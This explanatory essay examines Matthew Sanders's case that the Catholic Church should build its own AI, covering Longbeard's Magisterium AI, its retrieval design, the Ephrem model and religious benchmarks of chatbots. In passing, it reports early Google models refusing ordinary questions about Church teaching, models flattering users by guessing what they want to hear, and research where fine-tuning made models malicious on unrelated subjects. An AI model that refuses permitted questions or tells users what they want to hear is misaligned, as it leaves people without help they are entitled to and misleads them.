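# Matthew Harvey Sanders's argument that the Catholic Church should build its own AI

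## Who Sanders is and what he argues

Matthew Harvey Sanders is a Canadian entrepreneur and the founder and chief executive of Longbeard, a company that makes AI products for Catholics. Its best-known product, Magisterium AI, answers questions using Church documents, which it cites. It is named after the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. In lectures, interviews and addresses to bishops, Sanders argues that the Catholic Church should build its own AI systems, because whoever builds and owns such a system decides which values are built into it.

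Sanders calls what he is building "Catholic AI". In November 2025, on the *What is Catholic AI?* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that secular firms train their models to serve a very large audience with many different values, while he designs for one goal, fidelity to Church teaching. Sanders sells the products that his argument recommends, and he is the source of most of the facts here. That does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to keep track of which facts come from him.

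### From the archdiocese to the agency

According to Forbes' 2026 profile, *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*, Sanders is 44, grew up Protestant and converted in college, with more questions than he could take to a priest. His 2024 biography for DISC, a conference where IT directors of American dioceses hosted sessions, says he is also a former soldier and seminarian. He worked in the Office of Spiritual Affairs at the Archdiocese of Toronto. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the archdiocese was largely responsible for enforcing doctrine, and that the job taught him how hard people find the faith to understand and how little of the Church's intellectual tradition reaches them. He still repeats a maxim from his former boss, Cardinal Thomas Collins, that people who know where they are going are more likely to get there.

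Sanders founded Longbeard in 2015, according to the company's profile and the business directory Clutch. In late 2025, he also described the company as ten years old. The biography accompanying his December 2025 lecture at St Patrick's Church in Soho, London, gives the year as 2023. That cannot be right, because the host of ESG News' *Matthew Sanders CEO of Humanity 2.0 Interview with Matt Bird*, recorded in 2019, introduces him as the founder of Longbeard. The biographer probably confused Longbeard with Magisterium AI, which dates from 2023.

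For most of its first decade, Longbeard was a design and marketing agency. Media Temple's *Customer Spotlight* profiled it in its start-up days, when it had people in Toronto, Rome, Cape Town and Phoenix and was working for the Vatican section that supports migrants and refugees. A partner listing at Virtuous includes branding, web development, digital fundraising and "Digital Recruiting/Vocations" among its services, and the Holy See and aerospace companies among its clients.

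Sanders was meanwhile running Humanity 2.0, a venture he had co-founded to bring companies, governments and religious bodies together at the Vatican. In the 2019 interview he called the Church a "platform" and said it had more than 140,000 schools and 26% of the world's healthcare facilities. He thought it lacked ideas about how to use them. He saw the Church as a worldwide network that needed good technology well before he had any AI to distribute through it.

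### The turn to AI

Longbeard had looked at AI before ChatGPT, while working with Google on technology for the Vatican, but found every use it could think of for the Church too expensive. Sanders has explained the change of mind in more than one way. In April 2024, he said he was spurred by learning that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions, according to *Catholic chat bot*, a report for the US bishops' conference (USCCB). He told Thomas, in *Longbeard CEO, Matthew Sanders Talks Magisterium AI, Bridging Faith and Technology*, that it began when the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome wanted to open its library to people who could not afford to travel there. Forbes describes a business opportunity. All three accounts can be true, but only the ChatGPT one leads directly to the argument he now makes.

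Magisterium AI went online in July 2023 as a research project seeking more testers. The rest of the story is Sanders's own account, given to The Cognitive Revolution. He agreed to an interview with a Catholic news network, which he now calls a mistake. The story went viral, and the traffic crashed the site. Longbeard could not restore it because OpenAI was short of computing power and gave enough capacity only to large corporate customers. Fr Philip Larrey, a priest and philosopher who advised the company, then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman made a call, and the site was back the next day. Sanders took this as a sign that the project had promise and dropped the agency business. He calls the episode ironic, and it is, since Longbeard now warns Catholics against depending on a few secular firms but, by his account, owes its survival to a favour from one of them.

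Sanders had expected factual questions about doctrine, but within three weeks, according to Forbes, users were describing their own moral and personal situations and asking what the Church would tell them to do. The system could not reliably apply general principles to a particular life. In this second crisis, Longbeard considered shutting it down. Its staff reasoned that users would only go back to ChatGPT, which was worse, so they kept it running. Sanders's later case against abstaining from AI rests on the same reasoning.

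Longbeard is a for-profit company that had about 22 employees in November 2025, by Sanders's count. It has four main projects. Magisterium AI answers questions from a library of Church documents. Vulgate turns whole libraries into text that scholars can search, translate and summarise. The Alexandria Digitization Hub, which Longbeard runs in Rome with the Pontifical Gregorian University, scans historical collections with robots. Ephrem is a small language model that the company is training itself. Sanders wants families to run it on their own devices, and Forbes reports that it is expected to launch in 2027.

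He also founded the Builders AI Forum, which brings Church leaders together with people who make AI. Elhabbal, in *New CEO of Catholic AI group*, dates the forum to October 2024 and counts a November 2025 meeting as its first major conference, but Larrey, quoted in Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum*, called that meeting the second, after one in 2024 at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Sanders and David Nazar, the Jesuit who directs the order's three institutions in Rome, chose the participants. The forum covers more than Sanders's own programme, but about half of those present in 2025 went to the workshop on that programme, "Building and Scaling Catholic AI", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025). Vincent Higgins, a technology executive, took over as the forum's chief executive in 2026.

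### Three ways to specialise a language model

Sanders's argument depends on a technical distinction that much of the publicity about his products blurs. A large language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers train it by having it guess the next word, or fragment of a word, throughout an enormous quantity of writing. After each guess they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the correct fragment would have scored a little higher. To answer a question, the finished model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Its answers, which nobody writes in advance, depend on what the training text contained and on a later stage in which the developer rewards some kinds of answer over others. In Soho, Sanders listed the ingredients of a model as architecture (the design of the network), data and computing power; of these, he wants to change the data.

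The three common ways of adapting such a model to a special purpose differ in how much of the model they change.

Retrieval does not change the model itself. Suppose someone asks whether a Catholic may choose cremation. Software searches a library of Church documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to compose an answer. The user can check the citations, but the model still has the habits it acquired when its maker trained it.

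Fine-tuning changes a finished model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Sanders tried this and gave it up. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that fine-tuning may help give a model a personality but had not held up on the wide variety of unusual questions his users ask. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gave another reason to be wary. He co-authored research in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or insecure computer code became malicious on unrelated subjects, which surprised the researchers.

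A builder who trains a model from scratch starts with an untrained network and chooses everything that goes into it. This approach costs the most and gives the most control. Sanders has come to think that only this approach will produce a model that can be trusted to be aligned, that is, to act on the intended values, here those of Church teaching. Ephrem is his attempt to build such a model.

Forbes and ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) both describe Magisterium AI as "trained on" more than 32,000 Church teachings. Longbeard has gone further in its publicity, calling it "trained exclusively on authoritative Church documents". But Sanders described it on the podcast as a retrieval system built on another developer's model. Longbeard chose the documents but did not train the underlying model, so any worry about the values inside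 secular models also applies to Magisterium AI.

### The argument in five premises

Sanders makes his case in pieces, to different audiences. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems carry the values of the people who build and own them.
2. The values in secular systems conflict with Church teaching or dilute it.
3. Catholics can build a faithful alternative from the Church's own texts.
4. People already bring questions of faith and morals to AI.
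5. The technology will not stop, so abstaining leaves those people to secular systems.

Therefore the Church should build AI of its own.

Sanders used to put his opening claim less strongly. In the early interview with Thomas, he said that technology is a tool, "neither bad nor good", and that everything depends on how it is used. By June 2026, when he explained Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI to parishioners in the Archdiocese of Toronto's *A Closer Look at Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he was saying that a tool is never simply neutral, because it carries the intentions of its makers as well as its users. He put this most briefly in an interview with Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years: "Infrastructure always carries a worldview" (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). His argument needs the later view, because if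 only use mattered, a careful Catholic could use ChatGPT well and the Church would have little reason to build its own AI.

Sanders has two complaints about secular systems. The first is that a model trained on the whole internet has absorbed Church teaching together with everything that contradicts or garbles it, and so reasons, as he put it in Soho, with "the statistical average of the internet". The second is that a company's own choices can prevent its model from explaining that teaching. He says that Google's early models refused to answer certain questions about Church teaching, and that Longbeard had to abandon them. A good library and honest citations help a great deal with the first problem, but they are little use when a model refuses to answer.

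Sanders's most testable premise is that Catholics can do better. He bases it on the Church's writings, which he considers so consistent across two thousand years that a small company can train a capable model on them without a billion-dollar data centre.

Sanders bases his claim that people already take such questions to AI mostly on what he has seen among his own users, whose favourite subjects at one point included exorcism. His argument depends only on there being a good number of people who ask such questions and would ask them elsewhere if Magisterium AI were gone, so it holds even though visitors to a Catholic website are a poor sample of the public.

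When Sanders says that the technology will not stop, he means two things. In Soho he argued that a pause in AI development had failed because the United States and China each expect the other to race ahead. He told Shiner, more modestly, that when an institution bans the tools, people keep using them through private accounts and agents that the Church can neither see nor influence. His argument depends more on the second point, because even if the United States and China agreed tomorrow to train no larger models, Catholics would go on asking the existing ones about divorce and the afterlife.

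These points do not yet show that the Church should build its own AI. In the same interview, Sanders supplies the missing step by citing "a moral and spiritual obligation" to reach as many people as possible with the tools of the day, as the saints did with theirs. A Catholic who accepts that duty but thinks a chatbot is the wrong tool for it can grant all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

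Sanders uses "the Church" broadly in that conclusion. In Soho he named entrepreneurs, dioceses, schools and apostolates (organisations with a religious mission) as the builders, and universities already supply libraries and premises. He told Rome Reports' *Building AI and bringing back reality?* (2025) that the aim is "not to build one thing, but to launch a thousand ships". He is not asking the Vatican to open an AI laboratory, but in November 2026 he proposed that its new commission on AI help set a standard for judging how faithful different models are to Church teaching. Sanders describes Longbeard's role as the shipyard. The company has opened its systems to outside developers so that they can build on Magisterium AI and Vulgate, which would make many of the new Catholic builders its customers.

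## The values in AI systems and who controls them

In his interview with Shiner, Sanders said that infrastructure always carries a worldview and that "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say." These are separate claims, because a system can carry a worldview that nobody chose, and tests of mainstream models suggest that this happens often.

### How values get in

Sanders says values enter an AI system through the text the model learns from, its guesses about the user, and its owner's decisions.

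Sanders complains that secular models are trained to reason from the average of the internet. He thinks this matters more now that models work through a problem at length before answering, because long reasoning depends heavily on its premises. "Average" is a loose description, though, because a model will answer the same question differently if it is worded in the vocabulary of Aquinas rather than that of a self-help forum. The training text matters most when the user gives few such clues.

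Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that when clues are few, a model also tends to guess at the user's values and at what "they want to hear", a habit researchers call sycophancy. He worries about the one answer in a hundred where the guess goes badly wrong and somebody posts the result on Twitter. Sycophancy fits awkwardly with his first premise, because a flattering model reflects the user's values rather than the owner's. It might give a devout Catholic devout answers, but that would hardly satisfy Sanders, since Church teaching is supposed to correct the user as well as agree with them.

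Sam Altman of OpenAI sees this adaptability as a strength. In an interview quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, a Protestant study of chatbots, he predicted that everyone will use the same underlying model and add context to make it behave as they or their community want. If he is right, Catholics need to add Catholic context to that model but don't need to build their own.

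Sanders illustrates an owner's power with Google's early models, which Longbeard gave up on because of their refusals. He calls those models "unbelievably woke" but does not say which questions they refused. Longbeard later used Anthropic's Claude, then returned to Google, whose newer Gemini models he thought "pretty good". The refusals were therefore limited to one generation of models and are little evidence about Google's current ones. They still support the narrower complaint that a company building on someone else's model cannot control when such refusals begin or end.

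### The Dark Path, the Golden Path and sovereign AI

Sanders told Europe's bishops that whoever shapes AI will shape "the anthropology of the next generation", according to ThePrint. By anthropology he means an account of what a human being is. The account he fears is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. In Soho he said transhumanism quietly guides much of Silicon Valley, and he compared it to Gnosticism, an ancient heresy that treated the body as a cage.

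Sanders describes a Dark Path, on which people merge with machines or try to upload their minds, while those who have lost their jobs to automation live on a basic income and pass the time with digital entertainment. On his Golden Path, machines take over the toil and people spend the time this frees on their families, on service and on God.

Sanders offered his London audience no evidence of how many people in AI companies hold transhumanist views, and he drew the contrast less sharply on the podcast. There he said that the pope would accept much of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including its hopes of curing disease. He also called some form of basic income a necessity. He objects mainly to enhancement. In his view, a robotic arm for someone who has lost an arm restores what a person should have, but a brain implant to make a healthy child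 cleverer does not. A difference in worldview can change the advice a user gets on a hard question. Labenz, the podcast's host, had asked Magisterium AI whether to take a drug that would give him a thousand healthy years, and the answer was no.

Sanders also objects to a few companies holding all the machines. He draws on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, to argue for what he calls sovereign AI, controlled by the people who use it. Without it, he says, people become "digital serfs" who supply data to companies, buy back the models trained on it and accept the companies' moral terms. He would not give OpenAI the details of his whole life, because it has shareholders and a government could demand the data. He favours open models, which anyone can download and run, partly so that ordinary people are not helpless if someone uses a powerful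 AI for a malicious purpose. Labenz replied that parts of the open-source vision are frightening too.

Subsidiarity supports local control of AI more than it supports Catholic content. A family that runs an open model at home keeps control of its data and avoids the maker's later changes, but the model still reflects the maker's training. Sanders seems to accept this, since he avoids Chinese open models because of the biases they might contain, although in testing he found censorship only on subjects related to the Communist Party. A family that ran Ephrem, Longbeard's planned home model, might with good reason trust Longbeard more than OpenAI, but it would still be relying on values set by someone outside the home.

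### Flourishing as the target

For the most powerful future systems, Sanders wants researchers to work out what human beings need to flourish, check the answer against data, and train models to test their plans against it. He does not propose a code of ethics, Catholic or otherwise, and he thinks AI companies avoid the subject because nobody can settle "whose ethical framework" to use. He says a project at his Humanity 2.0 foundation found that people agreed more readily on what they need than on values, though he gave no figures.

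One of Sanders's examples is that it is good to have a mother and a father in your life, which he calls common sense. Most people would agree that a child does well with two devoted parents. Suppose, though, that two married women ask a model whether they should have a baby. If a child needs loving adults, the model can encourage them. If a child needs one parent of each sex, which is the more natural reading of Sanders's words, the model should express reservations, and there is no general agreement on that. Sanders knows that wider society differs from the Church here, since he says in the same interview that two men can marry although the Church does not recognise it. Appealing to needs therefore doesn't settle the dispute over values, because people with different values will describe a child's needs differently.

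Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, has in effect measured how far agreement about flourishing goes. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, put 807 questions to 20 leading models. The questions cover seven areas of life, based on a Harvard index of flourishing. AI judges scored the models out of 100 under a general rubric and again under a Christian one. These were the averages in December 2025:

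| Area of life | Points lost under the Christian rubric | Christian score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |

Sanders is right that people of different beliefs can agree on a good deal, especially about health. They agree less about what a life is for. In one sample question, someone was struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model suggested journaling and a therapist, and described forgiveness as good for the person who forgives. This answer scored well under the general rubric but badly under the Christian one, which treats forgiveness as a duty and includes Scripture and reconciliation among its criteria. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the two accounts of flourishing "diverge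 in substantive ways".

### How mainstream models handle Christian teaching

Gloo's scores are also evidence on Sanders's second premise, that secular systems conflict with Church teaching or dilute it. Across all seven areas, the 20 models averaged 78 on the general rubric and 61 on the Christian one, and every model scored at least 10 points lower on the Christian rubric. In June 2026, Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) compared 36 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 had the highest Christian scores, at 78, only 4 points below their general scores. Anthropic's models scored 16 to 19 points lower on the Christian rubric than on the general one.

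I would not lean on the exact numbers.

The Christian rubric is designed to reward explicit talk of Scripture, prayer and vocation, so an answer written for readers of any faith scores lower. OpenAI models judge the answers, including those from OpenAI models. The scores are also not very stable. GPT-5.2 had a Christian score of 66 in December and 78 in June. Gloo has a commercial interest too. When it launched the benchmark, it said that its own Christian-tuned models beat others by more than 30 points on faith. The rubric covers only what the major Christian traditions share, so it tests little specifically Catholic teaching.

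Sanders mentioned a result that complicates his case. Someone had just sent him a Protestant benchmark in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, beat Grok and Gemini. This was probably the one Michael Graham produced for The Gospel Coalition in September 2025. Seven scholars graded seven AI platforms by hand on seven questions that people often google, such as whether Jesus rose from the dead. DeepSeek R1 came first, with answers broadly in line with the Nicene Creed. Gemini and GPT-4o tended to present all sides, and Meta's Llama came last.

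The only one of these tests based on Catholic doctrine produced the harshest result. Bierzyński (2026), in *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era*, asked 15 chatbots to rate 20 statements drawn from a Polish bishops' decree on preparing couples for marriage. On a scale where 5 meant complete agreement, the average was 2.17. Baidu's Wenxin scored highest at 3.25 and ChatGPT o3 lowest at 1.50. But Bierzyński, a priest, told each chatbot to answer as "an intelligent being with your own beliefs", from a contemporary moral perspective. His test therefore measures whether chatbots endorse the teaching when pushed for an opinion, and a chatbot that can explain the indissolubility of marriage perfectly could still score 1.

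*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a study by a consortium of four religiously affiliated American universities, including Notre Dame, found that Catholicism was among the positions AI models favoured most. A simulated user told 20 models of feeling drawn from one position to another, for every ordered pair among 14 religions and non-religious positions. On average, the models responded warmly to joining Catholicism and less warmly to leaving it. Most models also tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, which may be sycophancy.

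The consortium's other main finding fits Sanders's talk of dilution better. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. Any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader earned full marks, yet the models mentioned religion less than people expect, as a survey of 1,125 Americans suggested. The researchers had chosen the 150 questions from a larger pool because those questions showed the greatest mismatch, so the result is better evidence of where the gap lies than of its overall size. The models mentioned religion more readily when answering questions about death or meaning than questions about practical troubles, where many believers rely on it most.

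Together, the tests support a mild version of the second premise. Mainstream models rarely attack Christian teaching, but by default they give therapeutic, even-handed advice that leaves out much of that teaching. They show little sign of the transhumanism Sanders warns about.

These results also count against the idea that an owner's beliefs pass straight into a model. Chinese companies are an unlikely source of Christian orthodoxy, yet DeepSeek led The Gospel Coalition's test, Wenxin led Bierzyński's, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had the best Christian score in Gloo's December results. The pattern is inconsistent, since DeepSeek averaged only 1.7 in Bierzyński's study and OpenAI led Gloo's table by June. The Gospel Coalition blames the companies' alignment teams for the differences, citing stock opening sentences that recur across answers. But training can produce stock phrases that nobody wrote,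 and a later presentation of the results, the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), also lists citation preferences and model weights as causes. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the published rules that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their models. They suspect the omission comes from a general preference for safe, secular advice.

If so, Catholics could ask the companies to improve their models, which would be cheaper than building their own. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the consortium's researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it, which they call calibration. Users can also get better answers by changing what they ask. The Gospel Coalition says that every platform it tested can give a perfect answer if the user asks for one consistent with the Nicene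 Creed. Sanders could fairly reply that a grieving widow will not think to specify a creed.

### Who controls Longbeard

By Sanders's own rule, Longbeard decides what Magisterium AI will and won't say. It chooses the library, writes the instructions for the underlying model and sets the tests. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the company is committed to free access to the Church's texts, and that in the long run he expects it to earn money mainly by recommending outside publishers' books and videos to users. That gives Longbeard a commercial interest in where it sends people with questions about the faith. It has also raised $3 million, according to Pulse Augur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M*, an automated summary of a Forbes story. Sanders distrusts OpenAI partly because it answers to shareholders, and outside investors could put similar pressure on Longbeard.

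Church authorities do have influence. Longbeard sought out members of the hierarchy as early users because they would notice mistakes, and Sanders says their feedback has helped enormously. He told ESG News that bishops and priests around the world had sent supportive notes. The pontifical institutions whose books Longbeard scans presumably have some leverage too, since they could stop supplying books. But Sanders does not mention in any of these accounts an arrangement that would let a bishop veto an answer, remove a document or inspect a model. Users have a more practical check, since they can follow the citations to the documents.

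Pope Leo XIV approved a Vatican commission on AI on 16 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The commission will share information among seven Vatican departments and draft policy on the use of AI, but its role does not include supervising private companies. Sanders wants the commission to help create a Catholic benchmark, which would let bishops judge Magisterium AI by a standard that Longbeard had not written but would not oblige Longbeard to change anything.

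TrueCatholic AI, a small rival, has made stronger written commitments to Church control. Its charter, as described in *Unapologetically Catholic*, gives the magisterium supreme authority over the project's content and commits TrueCatholic AI to handing the project to the Church if the Church ever wants it. Sanders's assurance is personal. Asked whether Catholics might one day have to evangelise AIs, he said, "I line up with what the Pope has to say about it." That commits Sanders but would not bind an investor or a later owner of Longbeard.

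## Catholic data, models and infrastructure

Sanders's third premise is that Catholics can build a good AI system. Control of a Catholic system is worth arguing about only if they can. Longbeard has made considerable progress in gathering the Church's texts and making them usable, but its own model is unfinished, and most of the doubt about the premise concerns that model.

### From the shelf to the citation

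The work starts in Rome, where robotic scanners at the Alexandria Digitization Hub turn and photograph the pages of old books. Longbeard piloted the hub with the Pontifical Oriental Institute and now runs it with the Gregorian University. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the libraries hold books nobody has opened in a hundred years. Publishers have also begun to bring material. The Catholic Herald (2026) announced a partnership with Longbeard to put its archive into new formats.

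Vulgate, Longbeard's processing software, turns the photographs into text by optical character recognition. It then builds what Sanders called in Soho a "vector map" of Catholic thought. A vector here is a long list of numbers that software computes for each passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In his example, the map links a twelfth-century homily to a twentieth-century decree of canon law. The same method lets a search find a passage that shares no words with the question, so a mother who asks why her child is ill could get a papal letter on redemptive suffering.

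Sanders wants to remove people from this process entirely. That would speed it up, but if the software drops the word "not" from a decree, users will get a false teaching with a genuine citation, and few will check it against a photograph of the page.

Magisterium AI went online in July 2023 with a small library. Sanders remembers about 600 documents, while *Theology and the machine*, a report from around the launch, gives 456, including 90 encyclicals. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) gives 3,600 for September 2023 and 26,323 for 28 April 2025. Ang teaches at a pontifical university in Rome, and Longbeard let him see confidential company material. Sanders put the total at over 28,000 in November 2025 and over 29,000 in December, and Forbes put it at over 32,000 in 2026. These counts are only a rough guide to the library's size, because Sanders says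 one "document" can be a whole set of books.

Longbeard's early library consisted of catechisms, codes and encyclicals, which state principles, but users were asking about their marriages and jobs. The company noticed that popes had been applying doctrine to ordinary life for centuries in their homilies and public audiences. Sanders says that adding these made "a huge difference", though he gives no figures.

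The model receives standing instructions along with the passages retrieved for a question. Sanders says it is also always given certain documents on fundamental matters. Separate tools look up information the model cannot work out, such as the day's Mass readings.

Other developers can use the same system through a programming interface, which lets their software send questions and receive answers. Hallow, a prayer app that Sanders calls the largest in the world, uses it for its chat feature. Ang counted 63 users of the interface in April 2025. Sanders opened it partly because reporters kept calling him whenever another developer's Catholic chatbot gave a strange answer. Small developers no longer have to assemble their own libraries, and Longbeard learns from Hallow's feedback where its library needs more material. However, a mistake at Longbeard can appear in several apps at once.

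### Whose model writes the answers

The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) said the only sources "in this large language model" were 27,000 Church documents. Even Ang, who knows the system well, calls it "trained on" a curated selection. Like other reports, both confuse the library of documents with the model.

One of Ang's tests, from January 2025, shows why the wording matters. He asked Magisterium AI about papal bulls of 1400, 1427 and 1489 that let certain abbots, who were priests but not bishops, confer holy orders. It attributed these exceptions to the pastoral needs of monasteries. Ang found that plausible, but the answer cited only the Code of Canon Law. The explanation probably came from the underlying model's general training, and a reader who saw the citation could easily assume that it covered the whole answer. Magisterium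 AI still did better than ChatGPT, which answered that such ordinations would be invalid. The Church has never said that of the ordinations made under the bulls. Google's Gemini did about as well as Magisterium AI.

By November 2025, Longbeard had moved from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to an open model that Sanders called "OSS", probably OpenAI's gpt-oss. It ran the model on the servers of Groq, a company that specialises in running models fast. Forbes wrote in 2026 that the system relies on "Gemini and GPT models". The two accounts are compatible if Forbes counted gpt-oss as a GPT model and Longbeard had resumed using Gemini. Sanders had said he would switch "in a heartbeat" to any model that did much better on his tests.

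Users cannot easily tell which model they are getting. Labenz had guessed GPT-5, and a Catholic critic wondered in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, a reply to the Soho lecture, whether it was Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Each change of model alters how the system behaves, even though the library it draws on stays the same.

### Why retrieval is not enough for Sanders

Sanders would rather not depend on anyone else's model, even an open one. He says a secular model has many value systems "banging around" in it, and he doubts that retrieval can keep them all out of the answers. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem, because it alters the same parameters that hold the model's other abilities. Examples that improve its answers on canon law can make its answers to a grieving parent worse.

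Sanders worried about the one wrong answer in a hundred, though he was not reporting a measured rate. An error rate of 1% would produce 1,000 wrong answers over 100,000 questions. Ang reports that Magisterium AI averaged 2,440 prompts a day in the period up to April 2025, and at that pace it would receive 100,000 in about six weeks. Sanders has spent years winning over bishops' conferences, and one bad answer on social media could undo some of that work.

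Training from scratch would not remove chance, because Ephrem, like every language model, will pick likely words. New Polity complains that a chatbot's correct answers are only probably correct: "A dice-roll is still a dice-roll", however reliably it comes up six. Better training can make correct answers more likely, and that may be enough in practice, but to justify training from scratch, Ephrem would have to answer correctly more often than a strong general model with a good library already does.

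Others have tried cheaper approaches. Rhema's *Introducing BibleAI* describes a proof of concept built on Gemma, a small open model from Google. Rhema continued Gemma's general training on Christian texts, fine-tuned it on selected instructions, and then trained it to prefer some answers over others. Anyone can download the result and run it at home, as Sanders hopes people will do with Ephrem. TrueCatholic AI (2026) did no training. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a doctrinal charter of 2,700 lines and asked it 50 questions. The model scored a perfect 5.00 with the charter and 2.56 without it. TrueCatholic AI admits that it wrote both the charter and the test, so the perfect score means little, but the size of the gap suggests that instructions alone can change a model's answers a great deal.

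Sanders also has a commercial reason for wanting his own model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Longbeard will struggle to make a profit if it always relies on other companies' models, and that a small model of its own would make each answer cheaper. In April 2025, only 353 of Magisterium AI's 25,973 registered users had paid accounts, according to Ang. They would bring in about $1,400 a month at $3.99 each, the starting monthly price that November. Sanders has promised free access to the Church's texts, so he charges for extras such as voice conversations and biblical commentary. He also plans to recommend publishers' books, and those publishers would first run their catalogues through Vulgate.

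That promise matters to Catholics for reasons beyond price. Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, in a passage quoted by the Harvard scholar Risse, counts data, algorithms and technological infrastructure among the goods meant for everyone. Free answers partly meet that standard. But anyone training a rival Catholic model would need the scanned texts in bulk, and supplying them would be a harder test of Longbeard's generosity.

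### Ephrem so far

In November 2025, Sanders said that Longbeard had trained two versions of Ephrem and released neither for general use. The second has 3 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. By his account, it scored 50% better on Longbeard's fidelity benchmark than the next comparable model. (He began by saying "order of magnitude" and corrected himself.)

The figure is hard to interpret. If "comparable" means similar in size, Ephrem 2 beat other small models, which is weak evidence of how it would do against the much larger ones behind Magisterium AI. A 50% lead could also mean 30 points against 20 or 90 against 60. Sanders spoke of training the model "according to a very specific eval set" (a collection of test questions). If the benchmark guided the training, part of the lead may come from practice for that test.

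Sanders acknowledged that the Catholic collection did not contain enough text to teach a model many languages, or to teach it to reason, which takes even more. Longbeard had to add outside data, then train the model to use that data for tasks such as understanding Korean and the Catholic texts for deciding what to say about God. He called this "a messy process". The engineers test the model at each stage to see whether new data has damaged what it learned before. They also had to consider settling for six languages instead of twenty. Magisterium AI, which runs on other companies' models, works in more than fifty, so a switch to Ephrem could leave many Catholics outside Europe and the Americas worse off.

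Sanders hoped to finish training a third version of Ephrem by the end of 2025 and then try it on unusual questions alongside the existing system. In June 2026, Forbes and ThePrint gave 2027 as the launch date. Training and launch are different milestones, but the dates are more than a year apart. In November 2026, Shiner gave Magisterium AI and Vulgate as his examples of what Longbeard had built. The company does not appear to have published results for a third Ephrem.

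His description of the product has changed too. In Soho, he compared it to JARVIS, the computer butler in the Iron Man films, which would manage a family's calendar, health records and money. Forbes describes a product that suggests saints, readings, prayers and habits based on a user's question, which is a narrower task and better suited to a small model.

The Soho version would also use a large commercial model in the cloud for questions too hard for it to answer alone. Suppose a man with a painful illness asks Ephrem what to make of his suffering. Ephrem removes his name, location and other identifying details before sending the question to the cloud model, then compares the answer with the Catholic texts before showing it to him. In Sanders's example, the cloud model treats suffering as meaningless, something to eliminate at all costs. Ephrem flags this and adds that, in Catholic tradition,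 suffering "can be redemptive and united to the Cross."

Removing the man's name from a question is easy, but details such as a rare disease and a daughter's wedding in May could still identify him. Comparing the answer with Church teaching is harder, because Ephrem would be judging a reply to a question it could not answer well itself. This can work for blatant errors, since detecting a contradiction of the Catechism takes less skill than writing good advice. But mainstream models more often leave religion out than contradict it, so Ephrem would have to detect what was missing. It would also have to avoid flagging sound advice about pain relief, which the Church permits.

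### Whether the texts are as consistent as Sanders says

Sanders's case for a small, cheap model rests on his claim that the Church's texts are "Radically Consistent". In Soho he said, "We have a technical advantage because we have the Truth."

Sanders has a point about data in general. Engineers have built capable small models, such as the Phi series he cites, by selecting clear, well-reasoned text. The Church has plenty of careful argument to offer, and Aquinas is surely better training in logic than online comments. But training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A model would learn just as efficiently from a consistent body of error, so any advantage of Catholic text comes from its consistency rather than its truth.

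The wording of the texts is less consistent than Sanders says. Aquinas wrote that killing a dangerous sinner to protect the community is "praiseworthy and advantageous". Since 2018, the Catechism has called the death penalty "inadmissible". Many Catholics see this as development, a deeper understanding of something the Church already taught. The Jesuit magazine America (2024) describes the Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita* as a case study of such development, in which the Church came to understand human dignity better over many centuries. On that view, Sanders can say that the underlying principles never changed. But a model trained on the wording alone learns to continue a sentence about execution as Aquinas would in one setting and as the Catechism would in another, unless someone specifies which text now governs.

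Documents also differ in authority. A council's decree outranks a papal homily, which outranks a learned friar's opinion, however well argued. The many homilies Longbeard added improved its pastoral answers but made these differences harder to handle. A builder can label each text with its date and rank, or write training examples that explain how the texts fit together. Much of the consistency then comes from the people doing the labelling, and theologians do not always agree on the labels. Ang argues that Catholic AI needs a grasp of Scripture, of theology as a whole, and of how ideas and language have changed, as well as documents.

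Existing models already have some of that grasp. When Ang asked about Aquinas and the Catechism, Magisterium AI answered that doctrine had developed and that modern societies have other ways to keep people safe. Ang judged this answer more complete and better organised than ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT also explained the change as development. Its training on a broad range of historical texts probably helped. Sanders would leave much of that kind of material out of Ephrem. He welcomes mathematics and code, but he would avoid general humanities data "like the plague" because nobody can verify which of two poems is better.

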